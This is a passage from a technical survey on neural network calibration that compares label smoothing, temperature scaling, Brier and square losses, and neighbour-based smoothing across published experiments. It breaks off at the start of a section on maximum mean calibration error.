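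The mixture leaves the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, but every confidence above 1/K is too low. For a model with accuracy A, average confidence is too low by α(A − 1/K). With ten classes, 95% accuracy and α = 0.1, this gives an ECE of 8.5%, whereas cross-entropy with unlimited data would give zero. Label smoothing can improve calibration only if the model would otherwise be overconfident from overfitting, and it works best when the underconfidence it adds is about as large as that overconfidence.

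Temperature scaling cannot remove this bias. With two classes and α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.99 becomes 0.941, which multiplies its logit (here the difference between the two class scores) by 0.60. A true probability of 0.70 becomes 0.68, which multiplies its logit by 0.89. A temperature that restores one of them gets the other wrong:

| True probability | Learned probability | After scaling with T = 0.60 | After scaling with T = 0.89 |
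|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.99 | 0.957 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.777 | 0.70 |

An affine correction, (p − α/K)/(1 − α), restores both, but it assumes that the network has learned exactly the mixture. If the network has also overfitted its training set, the overfitting pushes it towards overconfidence, which the correction would make worse.

### Calibration in images and translation

Müller and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Inception-v4 on ImageNet, and a Transformer translating English into German. The Transformer predicts each token (a word or part of a word) given the correct translation up to that point.

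| Task | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| Translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and in translation, and half of it on ImageNet, where α was not tuned extensively. Temperature scaling did slightly better in the first two cases and clearly better on ImageNet. The results show that smoothing can replace temperature scaling, but they don't show that it calibrates better.

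On CIFAR-100, the smoothed target for the correct class was about 0.95, but accuracy was only about 72%. An ECE of 2.4% means that average confidence was within 2.4 points of accuracy, far below the target. Capping confidence at 0.95 could not alone have lowered it that much. The network must also have been less certain about new images than about its training images, and Müller and colleagues' plots of its last hidden layer show this. Training images of one class form a tight cluster, while validation images spread out from it towards the other classes.

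In translation, calibration also affects the output, because beam search builds a sentence by comparing the probabilities of several partial translations. Smoothing improved the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, but worsened log loss. Müller and colleagues then varied the temperature of both models. Any change made the smoothed model's ECE and BLEU worse. Raising the temperature of the cross-entropy model reduced ECE and improved BLEU slightly, but not to the smoothed model's level, so better calibration explains only part of the gain in BLEU.

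The cross-entropy model had the lower log loss at every temperature. Smoothing may have increased refinement error, but the bias derived above, which temperature scaling would not remove, could also explain the difference. A model that has learned the mixture gives the correct token at least 0.9 times its true probability, so its log loss can exceed the best possible value by up to −ln 0.9, or 0.105. In the original Transformer paper of 2017, smoothing raised perplexity, the exponential of log loss, from 4.67 to 4.92, an increase of 0.052 in log loss. The bias alone could account for all of that increase.

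### Tight clusters and distillation

Müller and colleagues traced a side effect of smoothing to the equal targets for the wrong classes. Write x for the activations of the last hidden layer and w_k for the weights that the output layer assigns to class k, which act as a template for that class. Expanding the squared distance between them gives

‖x − w_k‖² = x·x − 2 x·w_k + w_k·w_k

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is usually about the same, so a high logit x·w_k means that x is close to class k's template. When the logits for the wrong classes are equal, x is equally far from all of their templates, and the large gap between those logits and the correct one means that x is near the correct class's template.

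To see the effect, they projected the activations onto the plane through three templates. The training images formed broad clusters with cross-entropy, but with smoothing the clusters were tight and often sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Smoothing hardly changed accuracy, which went from 86.8% to 86.7% for a small network on CIFAR-10, from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. But it did lose information. In the ImageNet plots for cross-entropy, images of two poodle breeds varied in how much they resembled a tench (a fish), and smoothing virtually erased that variation.

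This matters for distillation, in which a small network, the student, trains on the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Those probabilities are useful partly because they show which wrong classes an image resembles. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with ordinary labels and dropout (random disabling of units during training) had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With smoothing in place of dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

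Shen and colleagues dispute that label smoothing and knowledge distillation are incompatible. They argue that smoothing mainly erases resemblances between classes that are easy to tell apart, and that it pushes similar classes, such as the two poodle breeds, further from each other. On ImageNet, smoothing barely changed the accuracy of their ResNet-50 teacher (76.1% with and without it), but accuracy rose from 71.4% to 71.8% for a ResNet-18 student and from 76.3% to 77.1% for a ResNet-50 student. The students gained more on a dataset of 200 bird species, but smoothing also improved the teacher more there.

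Different temperature settings may explain some of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 16 on the teacher trained with ordinary labels. High temperatures raise the teacher's small probabilities enough for the student to learn from them. Shen and colleagues kept the temperature at 1, where such a teacher's outputs are often close to one-hot. They showed that a smoothed teacher can work well, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary teacher at its best temperature.

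Some variants of label smoothing avoid giving every wrong class the same target. *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) replaces the uniform distribution with one that gives more probability to classes resembling the correct one. Label relaxation, which *probly* includes alongside ordinary smoothing, accepts any prediction that gives the correct class a probability of at least 1 − α, however it divides the rest. Acceptable predictions have zero loss, and others are penalised by their divergence from the nearest acceptable one. The loss of information caused by smoothing is also one proposed reason why it can harm selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low.

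### Choosing α, and tests on medical images

The best α depends on how overconfident the network would be without smoothing, which is not known before training. Testing each value requires another training run, so many researchers use 0.05 or 0.1.

In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, Huang and Razavian (2026) tested label smoothing where there is little overfitting to offset. They trained only a linear classifier on top of large pre-trained vision transformers, whose weights stayed fixed. They tested five models on each of nine datasets of retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Even with the best α for each dataset, chosen from 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, smoothing reduced ECE in only 21 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, while temperature scaling reduced it in 39.

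Smoothing helped mostly when the model was poorly calibrated to begin with. It lowered ECE in 17 of the 23 combinations that began above 5%, but in only 4 of the 22 that began below it. On a set of colorectal tissue images, for instance, it cut the ECE of a model pre-trained on ImageNet from 19.9% to 8.8%, but raised that of CTransPath, a model pre-trained on tissue slides, from 3.0% to 12.9%. The bias would explain this, since a model that is already calibrated has no overconfidence for smoothing to cancel. Some of the pattern may be chance, because an unusually high first measurement tends to be followed by a lower one, but chance would not produce CTransPath's rise of about ten points.

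An earlier medical comparison, *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), came to a similar result with label-aware smoothing, a variant that uses a larger α for common classes than for rare ones. The researchers applied it in a second stage of training, freezing the network's features and retraining only the last layer. They tested it on CIFAR-10, on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 whose rarest class has a hundredth as many training images as its most common, and on predicting lung cancer from CT scans. For the lung cancer task, they trained on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) and also tested on patients from two other cohorts, UPMC and UCD.

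| Test data | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label-aware smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.60% | 0.75% | 1.32% |
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 20.20% | 2.02% | 6.64% |
| Lung scans, NLST | 1.72% | 1.72% | 7.43% |
| Lung scans, UPMC | 12.60% | 6.53% | 24.23% |
| Lung scans, UCD | 10.10% | 6.73% | 31.03% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure on lung scans to the smaller training set, to labels that apply to a whole scan instead of a single nodule, and to the difficulty of the diagnosis. A simpler explanation for the NLST result is that the model was already well calibrated. That does not explain the results in the other two cohorts, where about half of the patients had cancer, compared with 11% in the NLST data. A model trained on data with one cancer rate and tested on data with another can be miscalibrated in ways that smoothing was not designed to correct.

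Combining remedies for overconfidence can also make calibration worse. On balanced CIFAR-10, focal loss alone reduced ECE from 3.60% to 1.22%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced it to 2.86%. Together they made the model so underconfident that ECE rose to 27.92%.

On the imbalanced images, label-aware smoothing had one advantage over temperature scaling, raising accuracy from 72.9% to 77.2%, though the experiment does not separate the effect of smoothing from that of retraining the last layer. Shen and colleagues found that uniform smoothing usually lowered accuracy on imbalanced datasets, for example from 41.0% to 40.0% for a ResNet-50 on an imbalanced version of ImageNet. Its benefit to accuracy also shrank as the number of classes grew, from an average of 0.9 points with 100 ImageNet classes to 0.2 with all 1,000.

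### Smoothing that varies by example

A single α softens every label equally, whether the image is clear or ambiguous. When several experts have labelled each image, their disagreement shows which labels should be softened. Liu and Hassanpour (2026), in *SCALE*, studied this on images of colorectal polyps, each labelled by seven pathologists. They trained linear classifiers on eight pre-trained models and measured ECE separately on the 164 test images where the pathologists split four to three.

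SCALE is a method for datasets that have only one label per image. It takes the examples that a trained classifier is most confident about and blends the model's internal representations of two from opposite classes. The closer the blend is to an even mix, the softer its label. SCALE then retrains the linear classifier on the original examples and the blends.

| Method | ECE, all images | ECE, disputed images |
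|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.035 | 0.191 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.175 |
| Uniform smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.151 |
| SCALE | 0.030 | 0.135 |
| Smoothing by pathologists' agreement | 0.028 | 0.123 |

Over all the images, the methods barely differ. On the disputed ones, uniform smoothing beat temperature scaling, and smoothing the doubtful labels more heavily than the rest worked even better. But the 164 disputed images average only about 11 per bin across 15 bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of around 0.09 if its predictions were evenly spread. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

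Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, object that uniform smoothing corrects only overconfidence and often overcorrects, leaving some predictions underconfident. Their method, FeDLaS, sets the strength for each example i during training:

α_i = 2α × σ(β g_i n_i)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, so α_i stays between 0 and 2α. n_i is the total size of the activations in the network's last hidden layer, measured in standard deviations from a running average. Bahavan and colleagues use it as an indicator of confidence because softmax probabilities cluster near 1. A small additional network classifies each example as overconfident or underconfident. It sets g_i to +1 for overconfident examples, so that larger activations increase smoothing, and to −1 for underconfident ones, so that larger activations reduce it. The constant β controls how sharply α_i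 responds. Bahavan and colleagues set β to 4, which gives an example one standard deviation above average either 1.96α or 0.04α, nearly doubling the smoothing or nearly removing it.

They also applied FeDLaS to margin-based smoothing, an earlier variant that penalises a logit gap only when it exceeds a fixed margin. These are their ECE values, in per cent, including results on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

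| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Temperature scaling | Uniform smoothing | FeDLaS, uniform | Margin-based | FeDLaS, margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 3.68 | 3.59 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 5.74 | 3.62 | 3.07 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.59 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 4.42 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.94 | 3.06 | 6.08 | 7.48 | 6.10 | 4.51 |
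| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 1.63 | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 4.97 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.56 | 1.81 | 1.55 |

FeDLaS improved on uniform smoothing in four of the six cases and did worse in two, so the claim that it improves consistently is too strong. The margin-based version improved in all six, though on CIFAR-10 most of the benefit came from the margin. Temperature scaling was still best on CIFAR-100, but its CIFAR-10 results look unusually poor, given that Guo and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both got below 1% there with other ResNets. Bahavan and colleagues took the cross-entropy and temperature scaling figures from an earlier paper and ran the smoothing methods themselves, so the CIFAR-10 comparison may overstate the advantage of FeDLaS.

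The results also depend on how predictions are binned. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100 with uniform smoothing, ECE rises from 6.08% to 8.87% when every bin holds the same number of predictions.

Bahavan and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer to identify aircraft models and bird species. With cross-entropy, its ECE was 25.6% on aircraft and 26.9% on birds. Uniform smoothing reduced these to 20.5% and 5.4%, and FeDLaS reduced them to 12.4% and 2.9%. These are large gains on the kind of task where overconfidence persists, but each result comes from a single run, without temperature scaling for comparison. Smoothing also raised accuracy on birds from 65.6% to 82.7%, a difference large enough to suggest that the cross-entropy model was poorly trained.

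### Smoothing between neighbours

Horowitz and Gal address the bias itself. Their method, NeSCal, keeps the original labels and cross-entropy, so the main loss is still strictly proper. It adds a penalty when the network gives different probabilities to similar examples. After an initial period of ordinary training, NeSCal finds each example's ten nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. It then penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ, between neighbours' predictions. The penalty's weight decays towards the end of training.

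Their analysis shows what this can and cannot correct. Suppose two neighbours get the same predicted class, with confidences c_1 and c_2 and true probabilities of being right a_1 and a_2, and write e_1 = c_1 − a_1 and e_2 = c_2 − a_2 for the errors. Replacing both confidences by their average reduces the expected sum of squared errors exactly when

(a_1 − a_2)² < E[(e_1 − e_2)²]

where the expectation is over the randomness of training. The neighbours must be about equally difficult, and their errors must differ. If both confidences are 0.95 and both true probabilities are 0.85, averaging changes nothing. NeSCal therefore can't remove overconfidence that neighbours share, which is the part that temperature scaling can correct, and Horowitz and Gal recommend neither as a substitute for the other. They selected every method's settings by validation log loss and compared test log loss before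 and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy, before / after | Label smoothing, before / after | NeSCal, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 / 0.186 | 0.229 / 0.219 | 0.184 / 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 / 0.158 | 0.184 / 0.183 | 0.175 / 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 / 0.849 | 0.897 / 0.895 | 0.803 / 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 / 0.807 | 0.839 / 0.837 | 0.776 / 0.761 |
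| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 / 1.442 | 1.482 / 1.456 | 1.413 / 1.410 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 0.813 / 0.731 | 0.641 / 0.636 | 0.802 / 0.729 |

On the four CIFAR pairs, temperature scaling helped the cross-entropy models much more than the smoothed ones, a pattern Wang, Feng and Zhang reported in 2021. After scaling, cross-entropy had the lower log loss on all five image rows. On the newsgroup articles, however, smoothing cut log loss by a fifth, and most of that gain remained after scaling, so smoothing must have done more than lower the model's confidence.

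NeSCal had a lower log loss than cross-entropy in all eleven of Horowitz and Gal's settings, both before and after scaling. Before scaling, the reduction was 4% to 12% on images but about 1% or less on text and tables. NeSCal was least competitive on ECE before scaling, as expected, because it leaves shared overconfidence in place. Connecting examples at random instead of by similarity gave a higher log loss in all three settings tested, so the gain depends on which predictions the penalty brings together.

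## The Brier loss: squared error on the predicted probabilities

Label smoothing limits a network's confidence at the cost of strict properness. The Brier loss remains strictly proper, and differs from cross-entropy in how strongly each training example pulls on the logits. For two classes, with p the predicted probability of class 1 and y the label (0 or 1), it is

L = (p − y)²

For K classes, it sums the squared errors over the whole probability vector:

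L = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

With two classes, the second formula gives twice the first, as *RCProb* (2026) notes, so Brier scores from papers that use different formulas are not comparable. The multi-class loss reaches its maximum of 2 when the network puts all its probability on one wrong class, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

### The same optimum as cross-entropy

Suppose the classes have true probabilities q_1 to q_K. Each entry y_k of the label is then 1 with probability q_k, so the two-class derivation given earlier applies to every class in turn, and the expected loss is

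Σ_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ_k q_k(1 − q_k)

The first sum is zero only when every p_k equals q_k, and the second doesn't depend on the prediction. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, training on the Brier loss would therefore produce the same probabilities as training on cross-entropy. For a single one-hot label, both losses are also lowest when the correct class gets a probability of 1. Any difference in practice has to come from finite data, a model that can't represent the true probabilities, or the path that optimisation takes.

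A limited model has to accept some errors, and the two losses rank errors differently. The table shows how much each of two errors adds to the expected loss, using the binary form:

| True probability | Predicted probability | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

The second error is about 31 times as bad as the first under the Brier loss, but the first is nearly three times as bad as the second under cross-entropy. A model that can't get everything right will therefore fit the middle of the range more closely under the Brier loss, and the extremes more closely under cross-entropy. Losses that share an optimum can also produce different models in practice. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models with five proper scores as rewards,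 and the resulting models differed in calibration.

### The gradient on easy examples and on confident mistakes

A network outputs logits, so the gradient that matters is the one on the logits. With two classes, p is the logistic function of the logit z, and its derivative is p(1 − p). The chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = 2(p − y)p(1 − p)

The cross-entropy gradient is p − y, so the Brier gradient is the same quantity multiplied by 2p(1 − p). That factor is one half at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. When the true label is 1, the gradients are:

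| Predicted probability of the true class | Cross-entropy gradient | Brier gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.020 |
| 1/3 | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.018 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0002 |

The Brier gradient is largest at p = 1/3, where p(1 − p)² peaks. A higher learning rate would make up for its smaller overall size but would not change the relative weight of different examples. An example at p = 1/3 has a gradient 67 times as large as one at p = 0.99 under cross-entropy, and about 1,500 times as large under the Brier loss.

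Training on the Brier loss therefore inflates confidence far less on examples the network has already learned, which is where the overconfidence of cross-entropy builds up. But it does not stop the inflation because, as under cross-entropy, the gradient reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logit gap can produce.

Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, calculated the slowdown for an idealised case, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on K classes, each a single point at right angles to all the others. Late in training, the remaining doubt 1 − p shrinks in proportion to 1/t under cross-entropy, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/√t under the Brier loss. Cutting the doubt to a tenth therefore multiplies the training time by roughly ten under cross-entropy and a hundred under the Brier loss. By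 their formulas, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about 28 times as long with the Brier loss as with cross-entropy at the same learning rate. The logits grow like the logarithm of time under both losses, though half as fast under the Brier loss, so a network that trains for long enough on data it can separate perfectly will still become nearly certain of every label.

The Brier loss also responds weakly to confident mistakes. At p = 0.01, its gradient is a fiftieth of the cross-entropy gradient. This helps if the label is wrong, because the network is less likely to memorise it. But the gradient is just as small if the label is right and the image is merely unusual or hard, so the network may never learn that example.

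Mukhoti and colleagues, who included the Brier loss among the methods they compared with focal loss, derived the factor by which focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient. With the focusing parameter set to 1, the factor is (1 − p) − p ln p. At p = 0.99 this is 0.020, the same as for the Brier loss, but at p = 0.01 it is 1.04, against 0.020 for the Brier loss. Focal loss therefore reduces the gradient on learned examples but not on confident mistakes. However, it is not a proper loss, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge.

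### Why many classes slow training down

With K classes, each probability depends on every logit. The derivative of p_j with respect to z_k is p_j(1 − p_j) when j and k are the same class and −p_j p_k otherwise, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z_k = 2p_k [(p_k − y_k) − Σ_j p_j(p_j − y_j)]

In the earlier example, with logits 4, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the gradient is (−0.012, 0.010, 0.003), about a fifth as large as under cross-entropy.

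The factor p_k at the front is what causes trouble. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 1/K, and at that point the gradient on the correct logit is

−(2/K)(1 − 1/K)

compared with −(1 − 1/K) under cross-entropy. The ratio is K/2. With ten classes the Brier gradient is five times smaller, and with 1,000 classes it is 500 times smaller, at −0.002 against −0.999. The gradients on the wrong logits are smaller by the same ratio, so both losses point in the same direction at the start, and a learning rate 500 times as high would make the first steps equal. It would soon be far too high, though. By the time the correct class has a probability of 1/3, the Brier gradient on its logit is nearly half that of cross-entropy.

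In the idealised model of Tsiolis and colleagues, the probability of the correct class grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)² under cross-entropy and to p²(1 − p)³ under the Brier loss. While p is small, only the leading power matters. Growth proportional to p takes a time of order log K to get from 1/K to a fixed level such as one half, whereas growth proportional to p² takes a time of order K. Their exact solutions give the following times to reach 0.5 at equal learning rates, here for the full sum of squares (their version of the loss has a factor of ½ in front, which doubles the Brier times):

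| Number of classes | Cross-entropy | Brier loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 56 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 510 | 65 |

Each time has to be divided by the class's share of the training data, so a class that makes up one example in a thousand takes a thousand times as long. The delay is longest for rare classes in a problem with many classes.

Real training is less extreme than this. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and no variation within a class. Adam and similar optimisers divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. This should offset much of the initial shortfall, but not the imbalance between examples the network has begun to learn and those it has not. Tsiolis and colleagues checked their predicted learning times on ImageNet features, but only for cross-entropy.

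Dropping the softmax and applying the squared error to the network's raw outputs can avoid the delay. In the same idealised model, each output then approaches its target at a rate that depends only on the remaining distance. The time to get halfway is about 0.35, again divided by the class's share, regardless of the number of classes.

### Square loss on raw outputs

The best-known evidence for squared error in classification comes from this softmax-free version. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, describe it as the Brier score, but they removed the softmax layer because it "appears to impede optimization". Their loss compares the raw outputs f_1 to f_K with the one-hot label, and for tasks with many classes they rescaled it:

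L = (1/K) [w(f_y − M)² + Σ_{j≠y} f_j²]

Here M replaces 1 as the target for the correct class y, and w gives that class more weight. With few classes, both are 1, which gives the ordinary square loss. Hui and Belkin set M to 15 for speech tasks with 42 and 52 classes, and set M to 30 and w to 15 for tasks with 1,000 classes.

They compared the two losses on 28 combinations of model and dataset in language, speech and vision, averaging five runs of each. Except for the learning rate and the rescaling, they kept the settings that earlier papers had tuned for cross-entropy. Square loss was as good or better in 22 of the 28, including 12 of the 14 language tasks and 7 of the 8 speech tasks. Many of the differences were small, and three of those 12 language results were ties. The table includes the largest differences in each direction:

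| Task | Network | Measure | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | LSTM with convolutions | Accuracy | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| MRPC | BERT, fine-tuned | Accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Librispeech (speech recognition) | Convolutional and LSTM | Word error rate | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | Accuracy | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
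| ImageNet | EfficientNet | Accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Rescaling only partly solved the problems square loss has with many classes. Square loss still took longer to converge than cross-entropy on both Librispeech and ImageNet, which have 1,000 classes. It also did worse than cross-entropy on two language tasks. One was enwik8, a text-prediction task with 204 classes, where Hui and Belkin had left the loss unscaled.

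An independent test was less favourable. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, 2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, tuning each loss separately. The rescaled square loss reached 77.2% accuracy against 77.0% for cross-entropy, and it was the only alternative whose improvement was not statistically significant. Label smoothing reached 77.6%.

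Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their last hidden layers for other tasks. On a dataset of car models, accuracy was 60.3% with features learned using cross-entropy, 54.8% with label smoothing and only 15.3% with square loss. They found that the losses that separated the classes more widely also left less variation within each class, as Müller and colleagues saw in the tight clusters of smoothed networks. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, square loss and cross-entropy gave nearly the same accuracy on cars (91.4% and 91.3%). The choice of loss matters here mainly to people who reuse a trained network's features without fine-tuning.

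### Calibration without the softmax

Hui and Belkin did not compare calibration, and their accuracy results don't measure it. In principle, the square loss on raw outputs gives probabilities directly, because the expected loss is lowest when each output equals the true probability of its class. However, a real network's outputs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and may not add up to 1.

Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, measured calibration by applying a softmax to these outputs after training, and ECE was often enormous. The reason is simple arithmetic. If the correct output is 1 and the others are 0, the softmax turns them into a confidence of e/(e + K − 1), whatever the network has learned. That ceiling alone accounts for most of the calibration error on several datasets:

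| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | e/(e + K − 1) | Difference | ECE, square loss | ECE, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| text5 (titles of research papers) | 5 | 84.6% | 40.5% | 44.1 | 46.7% | 14.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 97.7% | 23.2% | 74.5 | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| text20 (programming questions) | 20 | 80.8% | 12.5% | 68.3 | 69.2% | 16.2% |

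Not every result fits this pattern. On a two-class dataset of paired questions, a fine-tuned BERT had an ECE of 2.8% with square loss and 5.8% with cross-entropy.

Rescaling with M = 10 raises the ceiling on CIFAR-100 from 2.7% to 99.6%, and ECE was 12.7%, compared with 17.9% for cross-entropy. M thus acts much like a temperature that the user chooses before training instead of fitting it on held-out data. These ECE values depend on the choice of M and the softmax added afterwards at least as much as on squared error, so they are poor evidence for or against the Brier loss.

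Hui and colleagues proposed squentropy, which adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes to cross-entropy. The added term keeps the wrong logits near zero without limiting the correct one. Squentropy had the lowest ECE of the three losses in 26 of 32 tasks. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 10.9%, which is still high compared with what temperature scaling usually achieves, but Hui and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to any of the three losses.

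### Brier loss on probabilities

Fewer experiments have trained networks on the Brier loss proper, with the softmax or logistic function in place. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) did so on a two-class problem, where the slow start with many classes doesn't arise. It compared two kinds of network, and measured discrimination by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one:

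| Network | Training loss | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Cross-entropy | 73.3% | 0.832 | 0.1617 |
| LSTM | Brier | 72.8% | 0.827 | 0.1589 |
| Transformer | Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 0.847 | 0.1638 |
| Transformer | Brier | 73.0% | 0.843 | 0.1609 |

Training on the Brier loss improved the Brier score by just under 2% in both networks, while accuracy and AUC fell slightly. Since the networks became no better at telling winners from losers, the gain probably came from lower calibration error rather than lower refinement error. Recalibrating the cross-entropy models after training might have improved the score as much while preserving their higher AUC.

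Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, ran a more controlled comparison and included temperature scaling. The study covers the Brier loss and three relatives of it. The first replaces the plain squared distance with

L = ½ (y − p)ᵀA(y − p)

where the matrix A depends on how similar the classes are and how many examples each has. If A is twice the identity matrix, this is the Brier loss. The second adds further curvature to the squared distance, and both are strictly proper. The third adds to the second a penalty for small margins between the correct class and its rivals, and the penalty fades to zero during training. While it lasts, the loss is not generally proper.

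Sarkar proved that the gradient on the logits is bounded for the two related proper losses. The same bound, applied to the Brier loss, limits the length of its gradient to √2. The cross-entropy gradient, p − y, has the same limit, so the bound alone doesn't show that the Brier loss gives more protection against outliers. The losses differ on confident mistakes, where the cross-entropy gradient approaches √2 in length and the Brier gradient shrinks towards zero.

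The experiments used a small network with two hidden layers, five random seeds, and the same learning rate for every loss. Training ran for at most 45 epochs, and Sarkar kept the epoch with the lowest log loss on clean validation data. On Digits, a set of 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training loss | ECE, before / after temperature scaling | Log loss, before / after temperature scaling |
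|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.038 / 0.021 | 0.136 / 0.124 |
| Brier | 0.055 / 0.023 | 0.148 / 0.125 |
| Class-aware quadratic | 0.050 / 0.024 | 0.145 / 0.126 |
| Added curvature | 0.053 / 0.022 | 0.147 / 0.125 |
| Added curvature and margin penalty | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.150 / 0.126 |

Cross-entropy was the best calibrated of the five before scaling, but the differences nearly vanished afterward. The training schedule may explain cross-entropy's initial advantage. Early stopping on log loss ends training before much overconfidence can build up, so a loss that slows the growth of confidence has little to correct and may leave the network underconfident. The comparison is less informative about the long training runs in which cross-entropy miscalibrates most. With five seeds, the smallest p-value Sarkar's paired test can produce is 0.0625, so no difference in the study could be significant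 at the usual 5% level.

Sarkar also tested the idea that weak gradients on confident mistakes protect against wrong labels, by replacing 40% of the training labels on Digits with a random different class. The test labels stayed clean. Among the comparison methods were two losses designed for noisy labels, generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy:

| Training loss | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
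|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.5% | 0.762 | 0.391 |
| Class-aware quadratic | 92.1% | 0.684 | 0.350 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.4% | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.6% | 0.246 | 0.037 |

The quadratic loss did slightly better than cross-entropy, but its advantage in accuracy was well within the variation between seeds. Both were badly calibrated because they are strictly proper. After the corruption, the training label matches the original only 60% of the time, so a strictly proper loss is minimised at a confidence of about 0.6 in the original label. A network that reports 0.6 and is right 92% of the time on clean labels has an ECE of about 0.32. Generalised and symmetric cross-entropy are not proper. They are minimised by overstating the probability of the most likely class, and here this bias offset the underconfidence caused by the wrong labels, much as the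 bias of label smoothing can offset overconfidence.

Changing the curvature of the loss did not help with rare classes either. Sarkar built a synthetic ten-class problem in which the most common class had 30 times as many training examples as the rarest, and tested on balanced data. Cross-entropy and the quadratic loss both reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of about 16%, whereas logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequencies during training, reached 63%. Yet ECE was lower for cross-entropy (0.042) and the quadratic loss (0.035) than for logit adjustment (0.051), because the first two networks gave almost every class a probability near 0.1, which was close to their accuracy.

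## Maximum mean calibration error: penalising miscalibration directly

Label smoothing and the Brier loss score each training example separately, and any improvement in calibration is a side effect. A more direct approach is to measure the network's miscalibration on each training batch and add it to cross-entropy as a penalty. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018) proposed such a measure, maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*.

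### Why ECE cannot serve as a loss

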